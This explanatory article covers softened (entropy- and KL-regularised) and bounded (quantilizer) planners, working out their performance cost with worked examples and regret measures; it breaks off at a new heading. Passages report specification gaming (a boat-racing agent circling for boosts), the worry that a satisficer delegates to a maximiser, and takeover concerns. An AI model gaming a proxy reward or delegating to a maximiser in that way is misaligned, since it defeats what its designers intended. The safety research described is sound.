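# How much expected performance softened and bounded planners give up

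## What are softened and bounded planners?

A planner is a procedure that chooses an action, or a sequence of actions, by predicting how much reward each option would bring. The textbook version, called a greedy planner, takes the option with the highest expected reward. A softened planner spreads its choice over several good options and favours the better ones, so an option slightly below the best still has a fair chance of being chosen. A bounded planner starts from a trusted pattern of behaviour, called its base policy, and may depart from it only by a limited amount. Researchers in reinforcement learning and AI safety have proposed both as replacements for the greedy planner. Both sometimes pass over the option they predict to be best, so their expected score on their own reward cannot be higher than the greedy planner's and is usually lower.

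### States, policies and returns

The usual setting for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at every step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. For example, an electric delivery van might be either charged or flat each morning. When charged, it can deliver or top up. Delivering earns a reward of 1 and leaves the van flat the next morning with probability 0.1, while topping up earns nothing and keeps it charged. When flat, it can only recharge, which earns nothing.

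A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that researchers who work on search call this a contingency plan or strategy. Two possible policies for the van are "always deliver when charged" and "toss a coin between delivering and topping up".

The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. If the run never ends, this sum may be infinite. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the common remedy, a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ and keeps the sum finite. The horizon is the number of decisions in the task or, with discounting, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the van's horizon is ten days.

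Value functions average the return over chance outcomes. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines V(s) as the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. For the van at γ = 0.9, always delivering has a value of about 9.17 from the charged state, while the coin-tossing policy has a value of about 4.78. Topping up once and then always delivering gives 0.9 × 9.17, or about 8.26. An action's advantage is Q minus V, so topping up has an advantage of about −0.92 under the best policy.

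Papers scale the discounted sum of rewards differently, which matters when comparing their formulas. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) multiplies the whole sum by 1−γ. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 whatever the value of γ, whereas without this scaling it is worth 10 when γ is 0.9.

Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is the average of −log p over the actions the policy takes, where p is the probability of each. The coin toss has entropy log 2, about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and a policy that always delivers has entropy 0. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from a base policy. It is the log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base policy's, averaged over the actions the policy takes. If the coin toss is the base, a policy that delivers with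 probability 0.9 has a KL divergence of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), about 0.37, and a policy that always delivers has 0.69. When the base policy is uniform, as the coin toss is, KL divergence equals the largest possible entropy minus the policy's own, so rewarding entropy and penalising KL divergence from the base are equivalent.

### Greedy planners, satisficers and quantilizers

The greedy planner takes the action with the highest long-run value, Q. ("Greedy" sometimes means short-sighted in computer science, but here the planner counts value all the way to the horizon.) It doesn't need randomness, and its choice doesn't depend on how unusual an action is.

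The oldest alternative idea is satisficing, which means accepting any option above a threshold. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) formally states the aim as achieving reward-based performance above a given level. The threshold sets only a minimum. If four plans pass it, with utilities of 7, 8, 9 and 10, a satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds may get 7, and one that searches longer may get 10. The definition also doesn't rule out the most extreme plan, since the best option passes whenever any option does. LessWrong's *Satisficer*, an index page on a discussion forum, lists posts from 2011 and 2015 in which Stuart Armstrong examined this problem, including the possibility that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. Any estimate of how much performance satisficing gives up therefore needs a further rule for how the planner picks among the acceptable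 plans.

The quantilizer provides such a rule. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from what it has kept. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. The quantilizer adds up base probabilities from the top of the ranking until the total reaches q at a cut-off action. Each action above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, the cut-off action gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero.

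No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, and this limit on the density ratio is what makes a quantilizer bounded. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0 it approaches greedy choice among the actions to which the base policy gives some probability. No value of q lets it choose a plan with base probability zero, however good the plan is.

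### Entropy- and KL-regularised planners

Softened planners add a term to the expected-utility objective. A KL-regularised planner maximises expected utility minus τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the base policy, where τ is the temperature. An entropy-regularised planner instead adds τ times the entropy of its policy, which is the special case where the base policy is uniform.

For a single decision the solution has a closed form, and the derivation takes three lines. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* is one of many recent papers to include it: *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets up the problem with a multiplier λ that forces the probabilities to sum to one. Write π(a) for the planner's probability of action a, b(a) for the base policy's and U(a) for the utility. Setting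 the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

U(a) − τ [log(π(a)/b(a)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a), and gathering everything that does not depend on the action into one constant, gives

π(a) ∝ b(a) · exp(U(a)/τ).

The planner multiplies each action's base probability by the exponential of its utility divided by the temperature τ, then rescales the results to sum to one. Raising an action's utility by τ multiplies its odds against every other action by e, about 2.7. The planner stays close to the base policy when τ is very high and becomes greedy within the base policy's support as τ falls to zero. Some papers, including *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), use the inverse temperature η = 1/τ, so a large η means weak regularisation.

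The softened policy has the same form when there are many decisions. Müller and Cayci apply the KL penalty at every step, discounted like the rewards. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) gives the optimal policy in each state as the base probability times an exponential in the advantage. The soft Bellman equation is used to include future penalties as well as future rewards in that advantage. A quantilizer can also handle many decisions by treating whole policies as its "actions" and ranking them by their return over an episode, as Carey does.

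### Ten schedules

We can compare the planners using the example of a delivery firm that must choose one of ten schedules for the day, with expected utilities from 1 to 10. The base policy chooses each schedule as often as the firm's experienced dispatchers do. They tend to choose middling schedules and choose the most ambitious one only 2% of the time.

| Schedule's utility | Base policy | 0.2-quantilizer | KL-regularised, τ = 1 | Entropy-regularised, τ = 1 | Greedy |
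|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.377 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.179 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
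| Expected utility | 4.79 | 8.05 | 8.74 | 9.42 | 10 |
| Largest density ratio | 1 | 5 | 18.9 | 31.6 | 50 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 1.48 | 1.68 | 2.52 | 3.91 |

The quantilizer's column shows how the cut-off rule works. The top three schedules have a combined base probability of 0.13, and dividing their individual probabilities by 0.2 gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35. The schedule worth 7 gets the remaining 0.35, rather than the 0.50 that dividing its base probability by 0.2 would give. The expected utility is 0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 = 8.05, which is 1.95 less than the greedy planner's and 3.26 more than the dispatchers'.

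The KL-regularised planner multiplies each schedule's base probability by exp(U) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The best schedule has half the base probability of the second best (0.02 against 0.04), but its exp(U) is larger by a factor of e, so its final probability is higher (0.377 against 0.277). The entropy-regularised planner ignores the dispatchers' habits and gives all ten schedules the same base probability. At the same temperature, it loses 0.58 in expected utility, against 1.26 for the KL-regularised planner, and the difference is due entirely to the change in base probabilities.

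A KL penalty does not necessarily give up less performance than a quantilizer's cap, even though the expected values here are 8.74 and 8.05. The settings τ = 1 and q = 0.2 have no common scale. At τ = 2, the KL-regularised planner's expected value is only 7.24, below the quantilizer's. It still makes the top schedule 7.3 times as likely as the dispatchers do, while the quantilizer's limit is 5 times. But its KL divergence falls to 0.60, well below the quantilizer's 1.48. Which planner gives up less performance therefore depends on whether the aim is to limit KL divergence or how much likelier any one schedule can become.

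The softened (KL-regularised) planner scores highest on the objective it was built for, which is expected utility minus the KL divergence. At τ = 1, it scores 7.06, compared with 6.57 for the quantilizer, 6.09 for the greedy planner and 4.79 for the base policy. It shows a loss only when the score leaves out the KL penalty.

### Where the ideas came from, and why anyone accepts the loss

The exponential rule is older than either research programme. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics to control theory, where Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 reached it independently, and then to Ziebart's entropy-regularised version of 2010 and the soft actor-critic algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues. This work had little to do with safety. Müller and Cayci give the usual reasons for adding the entropy term, which are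 that it encourages the planner to explore and makes the optimisation problem better behaved, so that learning algorithms converge faster. People who train language models later rediscovered much of the same mathematics. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses one KL-regularised objective to cover both training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check. The two differ only in the source of the reward, though the algorithms used in practice often optimise approximations to this objective.

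Quantilizers came out of AI safety research. LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates Jessica Taylor's first post on them to 28 September 2015 and a second, on avoiding Goodhart's law, to 9 January 2016. *AI, Ethics, and Society*, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, lists her paper among those from a 2016 workshop. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, repeats her motivating example of a maximiser that is given the task of winning money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Carey adds that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently developed the same method in 2017 for planning inside a learned model of the world, whose estimates of a plan's return can't be fully trusted.

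The common worry is that the reward the planner receives, the proxy reward, differs from the true reward its designers care about. Carey collects real cases of this. A learning system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to hit one boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were meant to evolve to walk instead grew long legs and fell over, because falling was a fast way to move. In each case the proxy matched the true reward fairly well for ordinary behaviour but very badly for the behaviour that scored highest on it.

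The ten schedules show why a bound might help. Suppose the top schedule works the drivers past their legal hours, and the fine brings its true utility to −10 when the planner had estimated 10. The greedy planner gets −10, while the KL-regularised planner at τ = 1 now averages 1.20, the dispatchers 4.39 and the quantilizer 6.05. The quantilizer's expected loss from the mistake is five times the dispatchers' (2.0 against 0.4), the largest multiple its cap allows when the mistake lies in a single schedule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the point with a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search for the most extreme apple may turn up the rotten one.

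The example favours the quantilizer because the planner's error is in a schedule that the dispatchers hardly ever use. If the planner had instead overrated their favourite, the schedule worth 4, the greedy planner would have lost nothing. A quantilizer's safety depends on its base policy, so someone has to supply one that can be trusted. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes getting such a distribution from a model trained on human text, but Jermyn ends up doubtful, arguing that quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more capable. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledges other weaknesses, including poor behaviour in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions already have very high or very low expected utility.

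## How is the performance cost measured?

The performance gap is the expected return of the best policy minus the planner's expected return. Both returns are sums of the plain reward, with no entropy or KL term. For the 0.2-quantilizer and the ten delivery schedules, the gap is 10 − 8.05 = 1.95. That figure depends heavily on the comparator, the policy that the planner is compared with.

### Four comparators, four costs

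Suppose the firm could also run an eleventh schedule, worth 11, that no dispatcher has ever chosen. The best policy overall now earns 11. The best policy within the base policy's support (the actions it gives nonzero probability) still earns 10, which is the most a quantilizer or a KL-regularised planner can reach. Many theoretical papers instead compare against the regularised optimum, the policy that a KL-regularised planner aims for, and subtract the KL penalty from both policies' scores. The comparator can also be the base policy, against which any useful planner has a negative cost.

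| Comparator | 0.2-quantilizer | KL-regularised, τ = 1 | Greedy among the dispatchers' ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy of all (11) | 2.95 | 2.26 | 1.00 |
| Best within the base policy's support (10) | 1.95 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Regularised optimum at τ = 1 (7.06 after the penalty) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Base policy (4.79) | −3.26 | −3.95 | −5.21 |

The top two rows differ by exactly 1, the amount the firm loses because its dispatchers never tried the eleventh schedule. The two rows are the same if the base policy gives every action nonzero probability, as Liu (2026) assumes in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

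Measured against the regularised optimum, the greedy planner has the largest shortfall of the three, although it earns the most reward. The shortfall in that row equals τ times the KL divergence from the planner's policy to the softened optimum. Liu extends this to many decisions by adding up the divergence over the states the planner visits, discounted like the rewards. The row therefore measures how far a planner differs from the softened optimum, whether or not the difference reduces its reward. A policy that ran the eleventh schedule even occasionally would have an infinite shortfall in this row. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, state the usual convention that the KL divergence is infinite when a policy takes an action the base policy never takes.

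The measured loss also depends on the starting state. Liu proves upper bounds for the worst starting state, while Hao and colleagues average over a distribution of starting states. The average can be much smaller than the worst case if difficult states are rare.

### Comparing gaps across tasks

A gap of 1.95 means little unless we know the task. If the firm counted utility in tenths, the same quantilizer would have a gap of 19.5. Scale also matters for the electric van, where the coin-tossing policy falls short of the best policy by 4.39 when we add up discounted rewards, but by 0.44 when we multiply the sum by 1−γ, as Müller and Cayci do.

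Dividing by the best policy's return seems to fix this, and it makes the van's loss 48%. But suppose the city now pays the firm a grant of 10 a day whatever the van does. Every policy's return rises by 100, and the loss falls to 4% although no van has behaved differently. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, raises both objections. The plain difference changes when the rewards are rescaled, and the ratio changes when a constant is added to them. Turner's alternative is proportional regret:

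proportional regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^min)

Here V* is the value of the best policy, V^π the planner's value and V^min the value of the worst policy available. The result lies between 0 and 1, and Turner sets it to 0 when all policies are equally good. It stays the same if the rewards are multiplied by a positive factor or a constant is added to them. The worst van policy never delivers, so the coin-tosser's proportional regret is 48% with or without the grant. Among the original ten schedules, the 0.2-quantilizer's proportional regret is 1.95/9, or 22%.

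Turner uses the measure to study planners that do not know the true reward. Reversing the sign of the reward turns a proportional regret of p into 1 − p. If the true reward might be either a given function or its reverse, any fixed policy therefore has a proportional regret of at least one half in one of the two cases. But if a supervisor replaces the policy after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps, the worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), which is about 10% when γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10.

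The share of the available gain uses the base policy as its zero point instead of the worst policy:

share = (planner − base) / (greedy − base)

The quantilizer's share is 3.26/5.21, or 63%, and the KL-regularised planner's at τ = 1 is 76%. Like proportional regret, the share is unaffected by changing the units or adding a constant to every value. The two measures can still give very different impressions. The dispatchers have a share of 0 and a proportional regret of 58%. If we add a disastrous schedule worth −90 that nobody would run, the quantilizer's proportional regret drops from 22% to 2%, while its share stays at 63%.

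For a bounded planner the share is usually more informative, because the base policy is a real alternative and the worst policy rarely is. But the share can mislead when the base policy is already good. If the dispatchers averaged 9.9, a planner averaging 9.95 would have a share of only 50% while giving up just 0.05. A small measurement error in either average would then change the share a great deal. A paper that reports a share should therefore also give the three returns used to calculate it.

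### Where the loss comes from

A softened planner can lose reward because its objective favours a worse plan, because it draws its actions at random, or because it has not learned its own objective well. These losses have different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

An experimenter can measure the loss from random execution by running the same trained policy once with its actions sampled as usual and once with the most probable action always chosen, over enough runs of each to compare average returns. The difference between the averages is the effect of sampling. For example, the KL-regularised planner at τ = 2 averages 7.24 when it samples, while its most probable schedule, which has a probability of 0.19, is worth 8. Random execution therefore accounts for 0.76 of its gap of 2.76. The other 2.00 comes from the softened objective, in which the dispatchers' habits outweigh the higher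 utility of the top two schedules. At τ = 1 the most probable schedule is the best one, so the whole gap of 1.26 comes from random execution.

"Running it greedily" can also mean taking the action with the highest predicted long-run value. This rule ignores the base policy, so in this example it recovers the schedule worth 10 at either temperature. For an entropy-regularised planner, the two rules choose the same action because its probabilities rise with predicted value alone. For a KL-regularised planner, they often choose different actions, so experimenters have to report which rule they used.

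Greedy execution does not always help when there are several decisions. Suppose a driver first chooses a depot. Depot A has one route, worth 10, and depot B has eight routes, each worth 9. At τ = 1, an entropy-regularised planner values depot A at 10 and depot B at 9 + log 8, or 11.08, because it earns a bonus for choosing randomly among the eight routes. It goes to depot B with probability 0.75 and averages 9.25. If we make it take its most probable action, it always goes to depot B and earns 9. Random execution was gaining it 0.25, and the softened objective costs it a full 1. (A KL penalty measured from a uniform base policy would not favour depot B, as it gives no bonus for having more routes. The equivalence between entropy and KL terms holds only when every state has the same number of actions.)

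Of these losses, only the one from imperfect learning can be expected to disappear with more data. Liu studies a learner that samples the outcome of every action in every state N times, builds a model from the samples and solves the softened problem in that model. The learner's worst-case shortfall from the regularised optimum shrinks as 1/√N at first, and as 1/N once N is large enough. The losses from the objective and from random execution stay the same as long as τ is fixed.

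On a small task, an experimenter can solve the softened problem exactly and subtract that solution's return from the optimum. The difference is the loss from softening, and any further shortfall in a trained agent is learning loss. On a large task, nobody knows the optimum, so experimenters usually compare the softened agent with a trained greedy agent, which has learning losses of its own. If the softened agent learned better, benchmark results can appear to show a negative gap.

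### Matching planners for strength

Lowering τ or q makes a planner greedier, so if we compare methods at arbitrary settings, the differences in performance mostly reflect the settings. To compare the methods themselves, we need to hold constant how hard each planner selects, which can be measured on several scales.

Temperature is a convenient measure within one task but not across tasks, because it has the same units as the reward. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes a planner at τ = 1 behave as it previously did at τ = 0.1. KL divergence and the density ratio have no units. KL divergence is an average over the planner's actions, while the largest density ratio is a worst case over single actions.

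For a quantilizer the natural scale is log₂(1/q), the number of bits of selection. Each extra bit halves the fraction of the base policy that the quantilizer keeps. One way to see why this is a measure of information is to imagine drawing actions from the base policy until one falls in the best fraction q. This takes about 1/q draws, and it takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down the number of the successful draw. Expressing the other scales in bits as well makes the example planners easier to compare:

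| Planner | KL divergence, bits | Log₂ of largest density ratio | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised, τ = 2 | 0.87 | 2.86 | 47% |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 2.14 | 2.32 | 63% |
| KL-regularised, τ = 1 | 2.42 | 4.24 | 76% |
| Greedy among the ten | 5.64 | 5.64 | 100% |

The quantilizer's KL divergence is slightly below log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 because its cut-off falls partway through a schedule. The two are equal when the cut-off falls exactly between two actions. Negrea, Campolongo and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers*, use the same fact in a problem where a learner must combine the advice of many experts over T rounds. Weighting the best fraction ε of the experts equally gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the uniform distribution over all the experts is log(1/ε). They measure how far the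 learner must fall behind the expert at the edge of that top fraction, instead of behind the single best expert, and in the worst case this shortfall grows as √(T log(1/ε)). Aiming for the top thousandth instead of the top tenth triples the KL divergence and raises the shortfall by a factor of about 1.7.

When a plan involves several decisions, a paper also has to specify whether a limit applies to each decision or to the whole plan. If a planner is allowed to make each action five times as likely, it can make a plan of ten actions 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) times as likely.

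Even a well-matched pair of settings compares the planners at only one point, so it is better to plot each planner's return against its strength over the whole range, starting from the base policy. A paper that tested a single temperature on the ten schedules could rank either method first. The methods can be compared exactly at equal strength in the single-decision case.

The curves also need error bars. If the firm tried the 0.2-quantilizer and the KL-regularised planner at τ = 1 for 20 days each, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.74 on either side of the measured difference, which is more than the true difference of 0.69 between their averages. After 100 days each, it would extend 0.33, narrow enough to tell the planners apart in most trials. Trained planners also vary between training runs because different random seeds lead to different policies. Running one trained policy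 for more episodes doesn't measure that variation, so an experimenter has to train each planner several times at each strength and calculate the interval across the training runs.

### Logarithmic regret is measured from the softened optimum

Since 2024, several papers have proved that a KL penalty greatly reduces the data a learner needs. These results compare the learner with the regularised optimum, so they do not bound how much performance a planner loses by softening.

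Most of them concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. The learner's regret is its total shortfall from the comparator over T rounds. With ordinary rewards, worst-case regret grows as √T, and finding a policy within ε of the best takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) reduced the number of samples to order 1/ε for the KL-regularised objective, so halving the error takes twice the data instead of four times. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound that grows only as log T, both for bandits and for tasks with many decisions. Hao and colleagues extended the 1/ε rate to Q-learning from a fixed dataset.

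The improvement comes from the smoothness of the softened policy. A greedy learner that slightly misjudges two actions may switch entirely to the wrong one, so its loss can be proportional to its error. A softened learner only shifts some probability, and near the regularised optimum a small shift costs an amount proportional to the square of the error. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short version of the argument. The squared error after t rounds is about 1/t, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives roughly log T. (Their "greedy sampling" means drawing from the softened policy for the current reward estimates. It is not greedy planning.)

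None of this limits the gap to the greedy planner. A KL-regularised planner at τ = 1 that already knew the utility of all ten schedules would always have zero regularised regret. It would still fall short of the greedy planner by 1.26 a day, or about 1,260 over 1,000 days, and the total shortfall grows in proportion to T. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* also notes that logarithmic regret on the regularised objective may not mean optimal regret on the ordinary one.

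The difference is clearest when regularisation is very strong. Liu proves that the base policy is within H³/(8τ) of the regularised optimum, where H is the horizon, τ is the regularisation strength and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a horizon of 10 and τ = 1,000, a planner that learns nothing and copies its base policy is within 0.125 of the regularised optimum, on a task where returns can reach 10.

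As τ falls and the softened optimum approaches the greedy one, the fast rates disappear or come with very large constant factors. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, regret for 10 actions and 1,000 rounds returns to the ordinary √T rate below about τ = 0.1. The bound of Wang and colleagues contains a factor of e^(2/τ), which is about 485 million at τ = 0.1.

Liu also considers using regularisation only to approach the ordinary optimum. With a uniform base policy, the regularised optimum is within τH log|A| of the ordinary one, where |A| is the number of actions. For a horizon of 10, ten actions, a target error of 0.1 and τ = 1, the regularised problem needs about a tenth of the data that the unregularised one does, by Liu's formula. But its optimum is only guaranteed to be within 23 of the ordinary one, which is more than the largest possible return. Lowering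 that bound to 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.004, which eliminates the saving in data.

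## How much does a quantilizer give up in a single decision?

A quantilizer making one decision earns, on average, the mean utility of the best fraction q of its base policy's choices. Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, U(a) its expected utility, and M the utility of the cut-off action. The quantilizer's expected utility V(q) is then

V(q) = M + (1/q) · Σ b(a) · max(U(a) − M, 0).

The quantilizer always gets at least M, and the second term is the average amount by which its choice beats M. For the delivery firm at q = 0.2, M is 7, the value of the cut-off schedule. The three better schedules exceed it by 3, 2 and 1, with base probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, so the probability-weighted sum is 0.21. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.05, and adding M gives the 8.05 found earlier.

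The expected performance a quantilizer gives up depends only on the upper tail of the base policy's utilities, especially on how far the best plan exceeds the other good ones. If the schedules worth 1 to 6, which fall below the cut-off, all became worthless, the dispatchers' average would fall from 4.79 to 1.82, but the quantilizer would still average 8.05.

The formula also shows that lowering q by 1% raises V(q) by about 1% of the difference between V(q) and M. A stricter q therefore gains almost nothing if the plans above the cut-off are nearly equal, but it keeps raising V(q) substantially if a few of them are far better than the rest.

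U(a) is the utility the planner expects from action a before it acts, which matters when results depend heavily on luck. Suppose every schedule has the same even chance of a good day. Results vary from day to day, but every schedule has the same expected utility, so a quantilizer does no better on average than the dispatchers at any q.

### Four kinds of utility distribution

In the simplest case, plans drawn from the base policy have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best fraction q of them have utilities between 1 − q and 1, with a mean of 1 − q/2, so a quantilizer gives up q/2 on average compared with choosing the best plan. A 0.1-quantilizer, which chooses at random among the best tenth, gives up only 0.05 because many plans have utilities near the maximum.

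The result is very different when plans either succeed or fail and success is rare. If the planner can tell which plans will succeed, and the base policy succeeds with probability p, the quantilizer succeeds with probability min(1, p/q). With p = 0.001, a greedy planner always succeeds, but a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds only 10% of the time because, although it keeps every successful plan, nine-tenths of the plans it keeps are failures.

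The choice of base policy therefore matters a great deal. A robot that sends random commands to its motors will almost never make a cup of coffee, and no ordinary value of q will help. If people operating the robot by remote control succeed half the time, a quantilizer based on their behaviour can succeed every time at q = 0.5. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn writes that a model that returns what a good human would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Jermyn suggests prompting the model to imitate an unusually capable person, which raises p but also makes bad outcomes more likely.

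If utilities are normally distributed, the mean of the top fraction q is φ(z)/q standard deviations above the average, where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. That is 1.755 standard deviations at q = 0.1 and 2.665 at q = 0.01, so making the quantilizer ten times as strict adds 0.91 standard deviations. A normal distribution has no maximum, so the gap to a greedy planner is infinite unless the number of plans is limited.

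Exponential utilities have a longer tail. With a mean of 1, the cut-off is ln(1/q), and plans above the cut-off exceed it by an average of 1, no matter how high it is. The quantilizer's expected utility is therefore 1 + ln(1/q), which rises by 2.30 with every tenfold reduction in q.

For each distribution in the table, the greedy planner chooses from a million equally likely plans with utilities drawn from that distribution, so that the best plan has a finite utility. In the last row, exactly one plan in a thousand succeeds.

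| Base policy's utilities | Base average | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Greedy | Share of available gain, q = 0.1 | Share, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 90% | 99% |
| Normal, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.755 | 2.665 | 4.86 | 36% | 55% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.00 | 3.30 | 5.61 | 14.39 | 17% | 34% |
| Success or failure, p = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.9% | 9.9% |

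The same 0.01-quantilizer gets nearly all of the available gain in the first row and about a tenth of it in the last. Any general figure for the performance lost by quantilizing must rest on some assumption about the task and the base policy.

### Taylor's limit on hidden costs

In return for this loss, the quantilizer limits harms that its utility function leaves out. Suppose each action does some hidden harm c(a), which is never negative and is unknown to the planner. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. MIRI gives the examples of 10 times the base policy's harm at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01.

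The proof starts from the limit on the density ratio. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The limit follows directly from the quantilizer's rule for every action except the cut-off one, which Carey checks separately. Together with the actions above it, this action has a base probability of at least q, so the share left over for it cannot exceed b(a)/q. Every action therefore satisfies Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all the actions gives

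Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a) c(a).

The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or which schedules cause it. If the dispatchers' choices cause a serious accident on one day in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer's choices cause one on at most one day in 100. The rate reaches this limit only if the quantilizer keeps all the dangerous schedules. If the danger is unrelated to a schedule's utility, the quantilizer will typically cause about as many accidents as the dispatchers.

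The theorem also helps with an old worry about satisficers, that they might reach their target by building a maximiser and delegating to it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base policy. If the base policy delegates to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, even if delegating has the highest expected utility.

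The guarantee fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. If half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, these average to zero. But a 0.1-quantilizer might keep only harmful actions and lose 100 every time. The theorem still applies to the harm taken alone, but this averages 50 under the base policy, so the limit is 500, which is no protection when the most an action can lose is 100.

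The inequality that limits the quantilizer's expected cost also limits what it can gain. It can raise the probability of a rare good plan by at most a factor of 1/q, the same limit that applies to a rare disaster. So if utilities are never negative, V(q) can't exceed 1/q times the base policy's average. The quantilizer reaches this limit when success is rare, since a success rate of p becomes p/q.

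### No policy with the same cap earns more

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. A policy maximizes expected utility under this limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left, which is what the quantilizer does.

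A formal proof takes one line. For any policy π that respects the cap,

Σ π(a) U(a) = M + Σ π(a) (U(a) − M) ≤ M + (1/q) · Σ b(a) · max(U(a) − M, 0) = V(q).

Actions below the cut-off contribute negatively to the middle sum, so leaving them out can only raise it. Actions above the cut-off contribute most when π gives them the largest probability allowed.

Carey's 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why a cautious designer should cap the density ratio rather than something else. If the designer knows only the hidden cost's average under the base policy, all of that cost might lie in a single action that the new policy makes far more likely. To keep the expected cost within 1/q times the base policy's for every possible cost, a policy has to obey the cap on every action. Carey concludes that varying q gives the best available combinations of expected utility and guaranteed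 limits on hidden cost.

This argument also counts against a compromise planner, which scores each plan by its utility plus a bonus for being common in the base policy, and always takes the plan with the highest total. The bonus steers it away from rare plans, but it still gives one plan all of its probability. Suppose the delivery firm's planner scores each schedule by its utility plus twice the logarithm of its base probability. It then always runs the schedule worth 8, which the dispatchers choose 7% of the time, so its density ratio is about 14. A quantilizer with the same cap, at q = 0.07, averages 9.14. When plans vary continuously, any single plan has a base probability of zero, so the compromise planner's hidden cost has no limit.

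All of this assumes that the designer has no idea where the hidden cost lies. A designer who knew, for example, that only schedules with more than 14 stops were dangerous could forbid those and choose greedily among the rest. Taylor's theorem also covers only one decision. When a planner quantilizes repeatedly, the factors of 1/q can multiply.

### Best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting

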